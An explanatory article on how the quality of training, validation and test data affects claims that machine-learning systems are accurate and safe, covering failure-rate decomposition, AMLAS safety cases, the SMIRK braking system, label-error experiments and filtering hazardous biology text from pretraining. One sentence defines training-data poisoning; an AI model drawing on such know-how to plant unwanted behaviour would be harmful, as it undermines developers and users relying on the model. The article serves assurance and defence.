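# How the quality of training and test data bears on claims that an AI system is safe and accurate

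## Training data, test data and claims about an AI system

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a program that recognises pedestrians or tumours, a developer collects examples instead of writing rules. An optimisation program then adjusts a large set of numbers in a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs closely match the examples. Developers build most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) this way, including the camera software in cars, the image readers in hospitals, and large language models, which produce text. The people who build, buy and regulate these systems want to know whether they are accurate and safe, and the answers depend largely on the examples that shaped the model and the cases used to test it.

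### Fitting a model and measuring it

The *training data* are all the examples used to fit a model's parameters, which are the numbers that the optimisation program adjusts. For an image classifier, each example usually pairs an input, such as an X-ray, with a *reference answer*, such as a radiologist's finding. Many papers call the reference answer a label or the ground truth. The program compares the model's output with the reference answer, computes a penalty for the mismatch, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times. A large language model is trained mainly to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting it on smaller, selected sets of examples. The training data include both the original writing and the fine-tuning examples.

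A low penalty on the training data is weak evidence that a model will do well on new cases. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* give the example of a straight line fitted to some points. The line can never do worse on those points than a constant, even if the points are random noise, because the line can be flat. More flexible models can fit chance patterns even more closely. Developers therefore keep some cases, called the *test set*, out of training and use them to measure the finished model. If 30 of 1,000 test outputs are marked wrong, the measured failure rate is 3%.

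Between training and testing, developers use a further set of cases, the validation data, to compare candidate models and choose settings. According to the Edinburgh notes, the test set cannot also be used for this, because the model that scores best among many candidates has often done well by chance and will do less well on future cases. The EU AI Act's definitions, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, make the same division: training data are used to fit the learnable parameters, validation data to tune the system, and testing data to evaluate it independently before it reaches the market.

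### Data as specification, data as evidence

In conventional safety-related software, engineers write requirements and break them down until a programmer can turn each one into code without ambiguity. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, point out that with machine learning nobody writes the most detailed level of requirements. The training data supply it implicitly. In their fictional example, an unmanned aircraft's neural network has to classify the aircraft's status as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. An engineer can write that requirement in one line, but only the recorded landings and their labels determine which combinations of acceleration, height and airspeed count as "landing" on a wet, unprepared strip.

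Training data act as a specification of what the model should do. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) observes that this specification is necessarily incomplete, and that the model is correct only with respect to the training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) holds that engineers cannot list the correct output for every input in all but the most trivial uses. If they could, according to Banks and Ashmore, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety-related job.

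The link between training data and behaviour is even looser for language models. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that training text rarely names the ability it helps to produce; a textbook passage, for example, may contain definitions, derivations and worked examples without asking anyone to solve anything. A developer who wants a certain behaviour has to work out which text will produce it. Everything in the data also acts as specification, whether or not the developer intended it, so a wrong reference answer is a wrong requirement. *Poisoning*, the deliberate placing of material in training data to give a model behaviour its developer does not want, amounts to an outsider writing a requirement.

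Test data provide evidence of what a model does without changing it. A wrong reference answer in the training data can make the model worse, whereas the same error in the test data makes its score wrong. *Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, therefore provides for a separate data set that an independent team can use for verification. Separate data sets can still share the same gaps. Developers often split a single collection at random into training and test cases, and if that collection has no night scenes, both sets omit night driving and the tests cannot expose the omission.

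### What an accuracy claim is about

An accuracy claim about an AI system concerns its performance under the *conditions of use*, rather than on old test cases. These conditions are the inputs, places, people and tasks that the system encounters once deployed, in the proportions in which they occur. Engineers in driving and aviation specify the conditions a system is designed for, and call this specification the *operational design domain*. A *slice* is a subset of cases that share a condition, such as night driving or patients over 80.

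A system's *failure rate in use* is the share of cases it gets wrong under its conditions of use. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expresses this exactly as a sum over every possible input. Each input contributes 1 if the model's output is wrong and 0 if it is right, multiplied by the probability of meeting that input. For a conventional model that has stopped learning, the probability comes entirely from the inputs, because the model always gives the same output for the same input and so repeats any error. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so for them the probability of a wrong output replaces the 0 or 1 in the same sum.

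### Why accuracy is not safety

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, treats accuracy and safety as separate properties. It defines accuracy as closeness to the true values, and a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm.

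An average failure rate does not reflect how severe the failures are. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each process 10,000 scenes. Detector A makes 100 errors, all of them false alarms that slow the car briefly on an empty road. Detector B makes 10 errors, and each time it misses a person in front of the car. Detector B is more accurate, at 99.9% against 99.0%, but more dangerous. Rare conditions make the problem worse. A condition that occurs in one case in 10,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, even if the model fails on it every time. The chapter *Safety* in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook gives sinkholes and unusual road layouts as examples, which rarely appear in test sets and barely affect overall accuracy.

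The other reason is that harm depends on the system around the model, so high reliability is neither enough for safety nor always necessary for it. In Pai's example, an aircraft warning system uses a camera model to look for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. Software gathers the model's detections over a sequence of 12 images before it confirms a sign, and the pilot, who is also looking out, remains the main safeguard, so a missed detection in one image need not harm anybody. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the same point with weather forecasts in aviation, where wrong predictions are usually tolerable because live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. It also notes that an accurate facial recognition system can do grave harm if used by people who want to persecute a group.

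Researchers disagree about how far this applies to language models. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast the traditional practice of judging a system in its context of use with work on frontier models, which typically examines dangers that exist before a model is put to any particular use, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject the assumption that safety is a property of the model. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. This argument is about where to put safeguards, so one can accept it and still hold that testing the model alone does not measure harm.

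A safety claim depends partly on a failure rate, usually a specific one, such as how often the system misses pedestrians at night, rather than the overall average. Safety and accuracy claims share the problem of estimating the rate in use from a test score.

### From the measured rate to the rate in use

Five rates connect the claim to the score, and each differs from the next in one respect. In the formulas, *x* is a case and Σ is a sum over cases. *w(x)* is 1 if the model's output on *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *s(x)* is 1 if the scoring marks that output wrong and 0 otherwise.

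| Symbol | Rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| U | Failure rate in use | Σ u(x)·w(x), where u(x) is the share of case x under the conditions of use |
| P | True failure rate on fresh cases from the population that supplied the test cases | Σ t(x)·w(x), where t(x) is the share of case x among those fresh cases |
| S | Failure rate as scored, on the same fresh cases | Σ t(x)·s(x) |
| E | Expected score of a test set assembled like the actual one, including any cases that reached the training data | Σ e(x)·s(x), where e(x) is the chance of drawing case x in that way |
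| M | Measured failure rate on the n cases of the actual test set | (1/n)·Σ s(x) over those n cases |

The gap between the rate in use and the measured rate is then

U − M = (U − P) + (P − S) + (S − E) + (E − M).

The equation is exact because, when the brackets are removed, P, S and E each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving only U − M. It needs no assumption about the model, the size of the test set or the independence of the cases. A positive term means that the score makes the system look better than it is, and a negative term means that the score makes it look worse.

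U − P is the population difference. It is positive when hard cases are more common in use than in the population that the test cases came from. Data are *representative* when their mix of cases matches the conditions of use closely enough for the claim being made. Survey statisticians face a similar problem called coverage error, which *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) describes as a mismatch between the list they sample from and the population they want to describe.

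P − S is the scoring difference, which arises when reference answers or scoring rules are wrong. It can be positive or negative, since faulty scoring may mark right outputs as wrong or wrong ones as right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) borrows from psychology and survey research the idea that a recorded answer differs from the true value partly at random and partly in a consistent direction.

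S − E is the leakage difference. *Leakage* means that the training data contains test cases, their answers or near-copies of them. Papers on language models often call this contamination. The difference is usually positive because models tend to do better on material they were trained on.

E − M is the sampling difference, which arises by chance from the selection of test examples. It averages to zero over many draws of the test set if nobody chose or tuned the model by its results on that set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark, a shared test set for comparing models, from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A claim about only the fixed questions can ignore the sampling difference, but most claims are about the wider population.

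In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split the gap between two test scores into three parts in the same way. They also point out that, for a single model, it is unclear how to distinguish the effect of tuning to a test set from that of a change in the population. The equation above has the same weakness, because a test measures only M. The size of each term also depends on the order of the steps. For instance, checking the scoring under the conditions of use would change the scoring difference but not the total.

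Because the terms can have opposite signs, a score can be right by accident. Take a model that looks for fractures in X-rays. In the hospital that uses it, 80% of the images come from fixed machines, where the model fails 2% of the time, and 20% come from portable machines, where it fails 12% of the time. The failure rate in use is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. All 1,000 test images, however, come from fixed machines, so P is 2%, or 20 true failures. The reference answers are wrong for another 20 images on which the model was right, and the scoring marks those as failures too, which brings S to 4%. Suppose that there is no leakage and that the draw was exactly average. Then M is also 4%, and

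U − M = (4 − 2) + (2 − 4) + 0 + 0 = 0 percentage points.

The measured failure rate of 4% matches the rate in use, but 60% of the failures in use happen on portable machines, which the test doesn't cover. Correcting the reference answers would lower the measured rate to 2%, making it a less accurate estimate of the rate in use. If half the hospital's images came from portable machines, the rate in use would rise to 7%, while the original score would stay at 4%.

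### Assurance, safety cases and data documentation

A test reveals only M, so the rest of the equation has to come from knowledge of how people collected, marked and separated the data, and from an argument that this knowledge is good enough. *Assurance* means giving justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that a system has a stated property. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describe it as a precise claim, a body of evidence and an argument that links the two. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), industries including nuclear, defence and automotive have used safety cases over the past six decades.

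*Data documentation* is the written record of where data came from, how people selected, labelled, cleaned and divided them, and what their known limits are. In the fracture example, one line stating that every test image came from a fixed machine would alert a reader to the fifth of the hospital's cases missing from the test data, which the score of 4% does not reveal.

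## How a safety case uses data: a road-sign detector worked through

To use data in a safety case, engineers have to connect a danger on the road, such as a car running a stop sign, to particular sets of images. The University of York's method for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the model, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. In each stage, engineers fill in a template for one part of the argument, and together the parts form a safety case for the machine-learning component. The method is mainly for models that learn from examples with reference answers, rather than for large language models. The paper illustrates it with an imaginary road-sign detector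 for a self-driving car.

### From a missed stop sign to a requirement on data

The detector draws a box around every object it finds in each frame of video and names the object. The main danger is that it misses a stop sign and the car drives into a junction. Engineers first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then consider how many stop signs the car will pass in that distance, how many frames the camera will capture of each one, and how much room the car needs to brake. In the example, this leads to three safety requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

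Two detectors can both meet the 95% requirement and behave very differently. Suppose every sign appears in the same number of frames. One detector misses each sign in one frame out of twenty, so the car has many other chances to see it. The other misses one sign in twenty in every frame, which could send the car through a junction without stopping.

Engineers next translate the safety requirements into measurable requirements for the model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a common score for object detectors, and require at least 0.90 for stop signs. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a sign usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall. A detection counts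 as correct only if its box overlaps the reference box enough. The score must also stay at 0.90 or above across stated ranges of weather, light and damage to signs.

An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that a detector meets the safety requirements. A detector that never raises a false alarm but can find only 90% of the signs scores 0.90 and breaks the 95% rule. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask developers to justify the threshold by showing that a model that reaches it also satisfies the three safety requirements. For the 1.2-metre requirement, developers must calculate real distances from the video images.

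The engineers write requirements for the data only after this, and they group them under four headings. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example of each.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the conditions of use and the equipment | The same model of camera takes the training images and the images in use |
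| Completeness | The data cover all the conditions that the engineers have identified as important | A security camera's data include both day and night |
| Accuracy | Measurement, processing and reference answers are correct enough | At least three experts check each image of a skin lesion |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | A weather model has nearly equal numbers of samples from all twelve months |

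Balance can conflict with representativeness. Including equal numbers of every sign helps a model learn the rare ones, but drivers see some signs more often than others, so an average score on balanced data does not estimate the failure rate in use.

### Why a separate team holds the verification data

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers fit the model and adjust its settings on the development data. They use the internal test data to compare candidate models and decide whether one is ready for release. The verification data are the test set for the safety claim, and no one runs the model on them until the developers have made that decision.

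According to Paterson and colleagues, verification data must be collected and managed independently of the model's development. This guards against leakage and against the luck involved in picking the best of many candidates. Even if no verification image reaches the training data, a developer who knows that the verification set is full of foggy junctions can collect more of them for training, and the model will then improve more on the tested conditions than on others. A separate team is also less likely to repeat the developers' omissions.

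The independent team should look for conditions in which the detector fails. Paterson and colleagues want verification data that over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This makes the test tougher, but it also means that the overall failure rate on the test can differ from the rate in use. Suppose that half of the verification images are foggy, compared with 1% of the images in use, and that the detector fails on 10% of foggy images and 1% of clear ones. The failure rate is then 5.5% on the verification data but about 1.1% in use. To calculate the rate in use, the team needs the failure rate for each slice of the data, here foggy and clear images, and each slice's share of the images in use.

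### Five requirements and five answers

For the road-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements and sketch how a developer might answer them. The last column of the table below lists questions that remain after each answer.

| Requirement | Answer in the example | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are representative of those from the car's own camera | The camera is different, but has comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether differences in colour, lens or mounting height affect the detector |
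| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so staff must remove those with signs that do not apply in the UK | Whether German roads and traffic are close enough to British ones |
| DR3: every box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | Labelling staff receive training, and checkers look at a random sample | How many errors the sample contained, and how many would be too many |
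| DR4: there are equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Developers merge rare wildlife signs into one class and drop surplus speed-limit images | Whether the car ever needs to tell the wildlife signs apart |
| DR5: images cover every viable combination of the listed conditions | Heavy rain is too rare in the data, so developers add synthetic images | Whether synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does |

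These are sensible engineering compromises, but two of them limit the claims the data can support. Removing images with foreign signs still leaves images in which traffic drives on the right and most signs stand on the opposite side of the road from where a British driver would look. The compromise on class balance redefines the classes until their numbers are equal, which is harmless for a claim about stop signs but would not be for a claim about every sign in the Highway Code.

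DR5 is far more demanding than it looks. The example lists four levels each for rain, fog and the angle of glare, and three each for ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. The number of combinations is

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728,

before developers remove impossible ones. Checking the conditions one at a time is much easier, because there are only 21 levels in all, and four well-chosen images could include every one of them. Those four images would cover 4 of the 1,728 combinations. Heavy rain, the level with too few real images, occurs in 432 combinations, a quarter of the total, so the evidence for up to a quarter of the table rests partly on artificial rain. Even 100,000 images would supply only about 58 per combination if they were spread evenly, and a real collection never is.

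### What the argument still assumes

The top claim in the AMLAS data template is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two claims support it, first that the data requirements are the right ones and second that the data satisfy them. Meeting DR1 to DR5 supports only the second. To support the first, developers write a justification report, which may draw on expert review and statistical analysis. No formula converts a degree of relevance or balance into a failure rate, and one of the open questions Paterson and colleagues list is how to justify the four properties from a safety perspective.

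The argument also assumes that the list of conditions is complete, but the list has no entry for snow or a dirty lens, for example. Paterson and colleagues require a justification for the list, but note that researchers are still working on how to show that an operational design domain is complete. The argument further assumes, as the template states explicitly, that the original hazard analysis produced the right safety requirements.

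Testing on the verification data can expose some weaknesses in the training data. If the detector learned poorly from synthetic rain, testing it on images of real rain should reveal the problem. But testing won't reveal gaps that all three sets share. A developer could use one German collection for all three and satisfy the written requirements without learning how the detector performs on British roads.

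Besides counting images with fog, engineers in the example apply a mathematical model of fog to the verification images and find the density at which mean average precision drops below 0.90. Formal verification can then prove that thinner fog will not make the detector misclassify any of those images. The proof holds only for those images and for fog that behaves like the model, so it depends on who chose the images and how well the model imitates real fog.

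### SMIRK, a complete case in a simulator

The road-sign detector is hypothetical, but SMIRK is working software, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and a safety case with all 34 of the documents and other items that AMLAS calls for. They limited the operational design domain to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

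Borg and colleagues ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios that varied the figure's speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. They added 100 scenarios with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. They then split the data by figure: three figures went into the development data, two into the internal test data, and three, including the only child and the only construction worker, into the verification data. This separates the data more strictly than a random split of the images, which would have put almost identical frames of the same figure in more than one set. One company led the model's development and a different one led the verification.

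In the verification data, the safety cage reduced false detections but caused the system to miss more pedestrians. Within 80 metres, the neural network alone made 330 false detections in 158,066 images, or 0.21%, against a limit of 0.1%. Some of these were boxes that fitted badly around a real child, for whom braking would have been correct. The cage cut the number to 23, but it also rejected real people. Over all distances, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 210 to 2,972, or from 0.14% to 2.0% of those that contained one. In the published counts by slice, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses (92%) were images of the construction worker. None of the three pedestrian figures in the development data wore work clothes. The paper reports this slice as "males", but it contains only one man, so the effect of sex cannot be separated from that of clothing.

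To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 possible combinations of conditions to 25 pedestrian scenarios that cover every pair of conditions at least once. Four scenarios used a pedestrian figure from the development data. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before impact. The detector was right both times, but the car had too little room to stop. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape.

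Training and testing in the same simulator does not show how the model would perform on real roads. The figures differ between the data sets, but the scenery, the light and the way the simulated camera forms an image are the same. The simulator supplies the reference answers, so there are no human labelling errors. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. Scenes contain only what somebody scripted, which Borg and colleagues identify as a particular weakness because the model has seen very few kinds of non-pedestrian object. In the gap equation, the verification data provide a good deal of evidence about P, the failure rate on fresh cases from the simulator, and none about U − P for a real car. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect that a version for real roads would need the biggest changes in data management and deployment.

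### Carrying doubt about the data into the target

Under AMLAS, developers are asked to document and justify the shortcomings of their data. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany wanted those shortcomings to change the threshold for passing a test. Their 2022 paper, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, also uses a stop-sign detector. A failure means the detector overlooks a stop sign without warning the car that it might be wrong. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.2%, shown with 99.99% confidence.

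If the test data were perfect and the car never left its intended scope, public streets in Germany, the detector would have to miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 stop-sign images. The limit is below 200, or 0.2% of the images, because a detector that is slightly too unreliable could miss fewer than 200 by luck.

Kläs and colleagues then allow for use outside the scope, for instance when the car crosses into France or a new design of sign appears. Nobody can test every such situation, so they assume that the detector always fails there. With *p* for the failure probability inside the scope and *q* for the share of use outside it,

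overall failure probability ≤ *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*.

They estimate *q* at 0.05% from records of where vehicles drive and how often signs change. For the total to stay within 0.2%, *p* can be at most about 0.15%.

The safety case treats wrong reference answers just as harshly. If 0.1% of the reference answers are wrong, each could be hiding a real failure, so the full 0.1% is subtracted from the allowance. In the simplest case, where the detector is never used outside its scope, it must then have fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. A detector with 100 misses would pass if the reference answers were perfect but fail if 0.1% of them might be wrong.

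Safeguards in the running system can win some of the allowance back, as the worked figures show.

| What the argument includes | Highest failure rate testing may support, perfect reference answers | Same, with 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also 0.05% of use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also warnings that catch 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also a satellite-position check that catches 49.5% of use outside the scope | 0.25% | 0.15% |

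This arithmetic sets upper limits on two terms of the gap equation. The allowance for wrong reference answers limits P − S, the scoring difference, to 0.1 percentage points. The allowance for use outside the scope limits U − P, the population difference, to 0.05 points, provided that the test images are representative of use inside it. Kläs and colleagues say that test data must be unseen in development, representative and correctly labelled, but they quantify only the last of these. The estimated share of use outside the scope also depends partly on expert judgement, and if the experts have underestimated that share, the result will look more precise than it is.

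The usual alternative to this calculation is to argue that developers have reduced the faults in the data as far as is reasonably practicable. Kläs and colleagues do the calculation because, they say, making the remaining faults small enough to ignore would cost far more than is reasonably practicable in most real projects.

### What the vehicle and aviation documents add

The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, now gives car makers guidance on much of the same material. It applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles. Its main addition on data is a life cycle for the data set, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises. Engineers specify, design, build, verify and maintain a data set much as they would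 a component, and carry out a safety analysis to find shortcomings that could endanger people. Maintenance matters for the road-sign detector because signs and traffic change after the developers have collected their images. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) holds that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions.

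The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the extra steps that a trained model needs. Engineers draw the development of conventional aviation software as a V, which runs down through requirements and design and back up through testing. EASA's version is a W, with added steps for managing the data, training the model and independently verifying both. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), from a research project for the agency, tested methods for measuring whether data are complete and representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, but none of the tools it tested could isolate even some of them, and expert analysis remained necessary in every case. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

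### The danger of filling in forms

Critics of safety cases worry that templates turn an argument into paperwork, because engineers will find something to put in every blank and assessors may stop reading once the blanks are filled. The work described above gives some support to this worry. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. SMIRK's requirement that the data contain both positive and negative examples was included partly "to preempt related questions by safety assessors", although images for training an object detector normally meet it automatically. Templates also take a lot of work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that people have to fill in and check argument templates by hand, which may not be feasible for large systems with many machine-learning components.

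The SMIRK safety case also records one requirement as met that may not have been. To limit clustered misses, the requirement allows at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images to have a missed pedestrian in more than one image. The results, however, use a limit of 3%. With the safety cage on, 2.3% of sequences in the verification data broke the rule, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the two limits may be a misprint.

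The best reply is that the same paperwork made the discrepancy visible. Borg and colleagues published a limit, a count and a verdict, so a reader can compare them. Without the safety case, the reader would have had an accuracy figure and nothing to check it against. The German origin of the road-sign images also comes to light only because someone had to answer a question about UK roads. Some newer methods are meant to make the answers harder to fake. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) attach each claim about test data to a notebook of code that an outside assessor can rerun, such as a search for suspicious reference answers. EASA advises aviation authorities to consider its themes for trustworthy AI together rather than as separate checklists.

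This reply works for only some entries. A test can disprove "fewer than 64 misses" or a count of images with heavy rain, but "the camera is comparable" is untestable unless somebody says beforehand how much difference would be too much. A safety case made up largely of such untestable statements would deserve the critics' description, even if it looked complete.

Even a well-argued safety case can go out of date. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS was used in work on a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Once the system was in use, its team had to reopen the hazard analysis because they found a danger that nobody had foreseen during design. The software could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but still mark too little of the tissue.

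## What faults in training data do to a model, and which ones inspection misses

AMLAS requires developers to argue that their training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but it offers no way to predict how much a given fault will harm a model. Researchers can measure the harm by damaging training data on purpose and testing the resulting model. Some faults do modest harm, and anyone who reads a sample of the data will notice them. Others are easy to miss because a few hundred documents among millions are enough to cause them, or because the data look harmless to every reader.

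### Random and systematic errors in the reference answers

Suppose a company trains a model to sort customers' messages into 12 topics, and 20% of the reference answers are wrong. Each training example pushes the model towards its reference answer. If the errors are spread evenly across the other topics, 80% of the messages about logging in push the model towards "login" and fewer than 2% push it towards any other single topic, so the errors partly cancel out. If the errors on these messages all come from labelling staff confusing login problems with password problems, the full 20% push the model towards "password".

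A crude calculation illustrates the difference. If the program sorts a new message by a vote among the five most similar training messages, breaking ties at random, the vote is wrong about 1.3% of the time when the errors are spread evenly and about 5.8% of the time when they all favour one topic. Both figures shrink as more similar messages are included in the vote, because the right answer still has 80% of the votes. But more data won't correct an error that staff make every time. If they mark every rider of an electric scooter as a pedestrian, a model that fits its data perfectly will do the same.

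Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how wrong reference answers in training data affect a model that picks one answer from a list. They fine-tuned the model on 2,818 short messages, after replacing some of the reference answers with wrong ones, and tested it on 1,065 new messages whose reference answers they had not changed. For the systematic errors, they used the wrong answer that models trained on the original data were most likely to choose.

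| Wrong reference answers in training | Test accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, systematic | 79.4% | −7.4 |

At a rate of 20%, systematic errors reduced performance more than twice as much as random ones did, and nearly as much as random errors at 40%. Each row with added errors comes from a single training run, and a language model wrote all the messages and answers. The 10% result is compatible with a drop of up to 1.7 points. Unlike the random errors, the systematic ones were consistent with each other and fell on answers that are easy to confuse, and Khan and Misri did no run that separates these two effects.

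Real errors are probably more systematic than random. When a second language model checked the test answers, it disagreed with 3.5% of them. In about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions (16 of 33), it chose the same tempting alternative that Khan and Misri had used for their systematic errors. They estimate that errors at this rate would lower scores by 0.1 points if random and 1.3 points if systematic.

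*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (Saif, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding errors to human-made and official maps. Models learned from these maps to mark features such as burned land, buildings and floods on satellite and aerial images. The researchers damaged the maps in four ways: they shifted them by random distances, made them coarser, blurred the outlines or left objects out. They adjusted the damage so that all four types left the same overlap with the correct maps. Random shifts did the least harm on all nine data sets. Errors in different directions may cancel out, but that can't be the whole explanation, because shifts in a single direction also did the least harm.

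The same experiments bear on whether to correct data or collect more. On the burned-land data, models trained on correct maps for a quarter of the images scored 14.4 points higher than models trained on coarse maps for all the images. On a set of French land-cover images with missing objects, the comparison was inconclusive.

In the road-sign example, checkers look at a random sample of boxes to see whether each contains the whole sign. If they report only that 3% of the boxes are wrong, they leave out whether the wrong boxes have something in common, which is more useful to know.

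### Missing slices and misleading clues

When the training data lack a kind of case, the model has to rely on whatever similar cases they contain. For example, SMIRK repeatedly rejected the construction worker, whose work clothes were missing from the development data. This doesn't show how the same model would have done if the data had included such clothes.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models predict missing parts of a protein's sequence, much as text models predict words. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a large protein database, once with its viral proteins and once without them. They compared how the models' predictions and laboratory results ranked mutations, using a correlation that is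 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 with or without the viral data. For viral proteins it rose by 0.196 with the viral data and by only 0.071 without them, so the gap between the two widened as the model grew. At the largest size, leaving out the viral data lowered the viral correlation by an average of 0.124 over 31 sets of measurements. If those sets were pooled with the 186 non-viral ones, the same loss would average about 0.018, which a developer could easily overlook.

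Counting examples does not always reveal which parts of the training data are thinly covered. Khan and Misri's model sorted 92% of messages correctly in a task with 12 topics, but only 74% in a task that mixed several languages. The multilingual task had the most fine-tuning examples for each possible answer, so an inspector who saw only the fine-tuning data would have thought it the best covered. Khan and Misri suggest that the weakness lies in the underlying model, whose original training text was English.

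A model can also learn a clue that predicts the answer only in its training data. Suppose the hospital that supplied the fracture images used portable machines mainly for badly injured patients, and these machines print a letter in the corner of every image. In that hospital the letter predicts fractures, so a model can lower its penalty by using the letter instead of the bone. It will do well on test images from the same hospital but badly in a hospital whose machines print no letter. A reader who checks the images one at a time won't see the fault, because every image is genuine, every reference answer is right, and the correlation appears only across the whole collection.

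People create such clues without meaning to. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used four-choice biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model trained on questions written in the same way could learn to prefer long answers and seem to know biology. For their own measurements, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone.

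### Leaving out hazardous text on purpose

*Deep Ignorance* is mainly about a gap that developers create deliberately. Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in *pretraining*, the long stage before fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing text on dangerous topics before pretraining would keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They used the biology test, and the kind of scientific papers it is based on, as a safe stand-in for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

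All their models had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They differed only in which text was selected. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Milder versions ran those documents through a small classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. Even the version that needed the most computation added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

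| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology stand-in, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology stand-in, model sees one answer at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge and language, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

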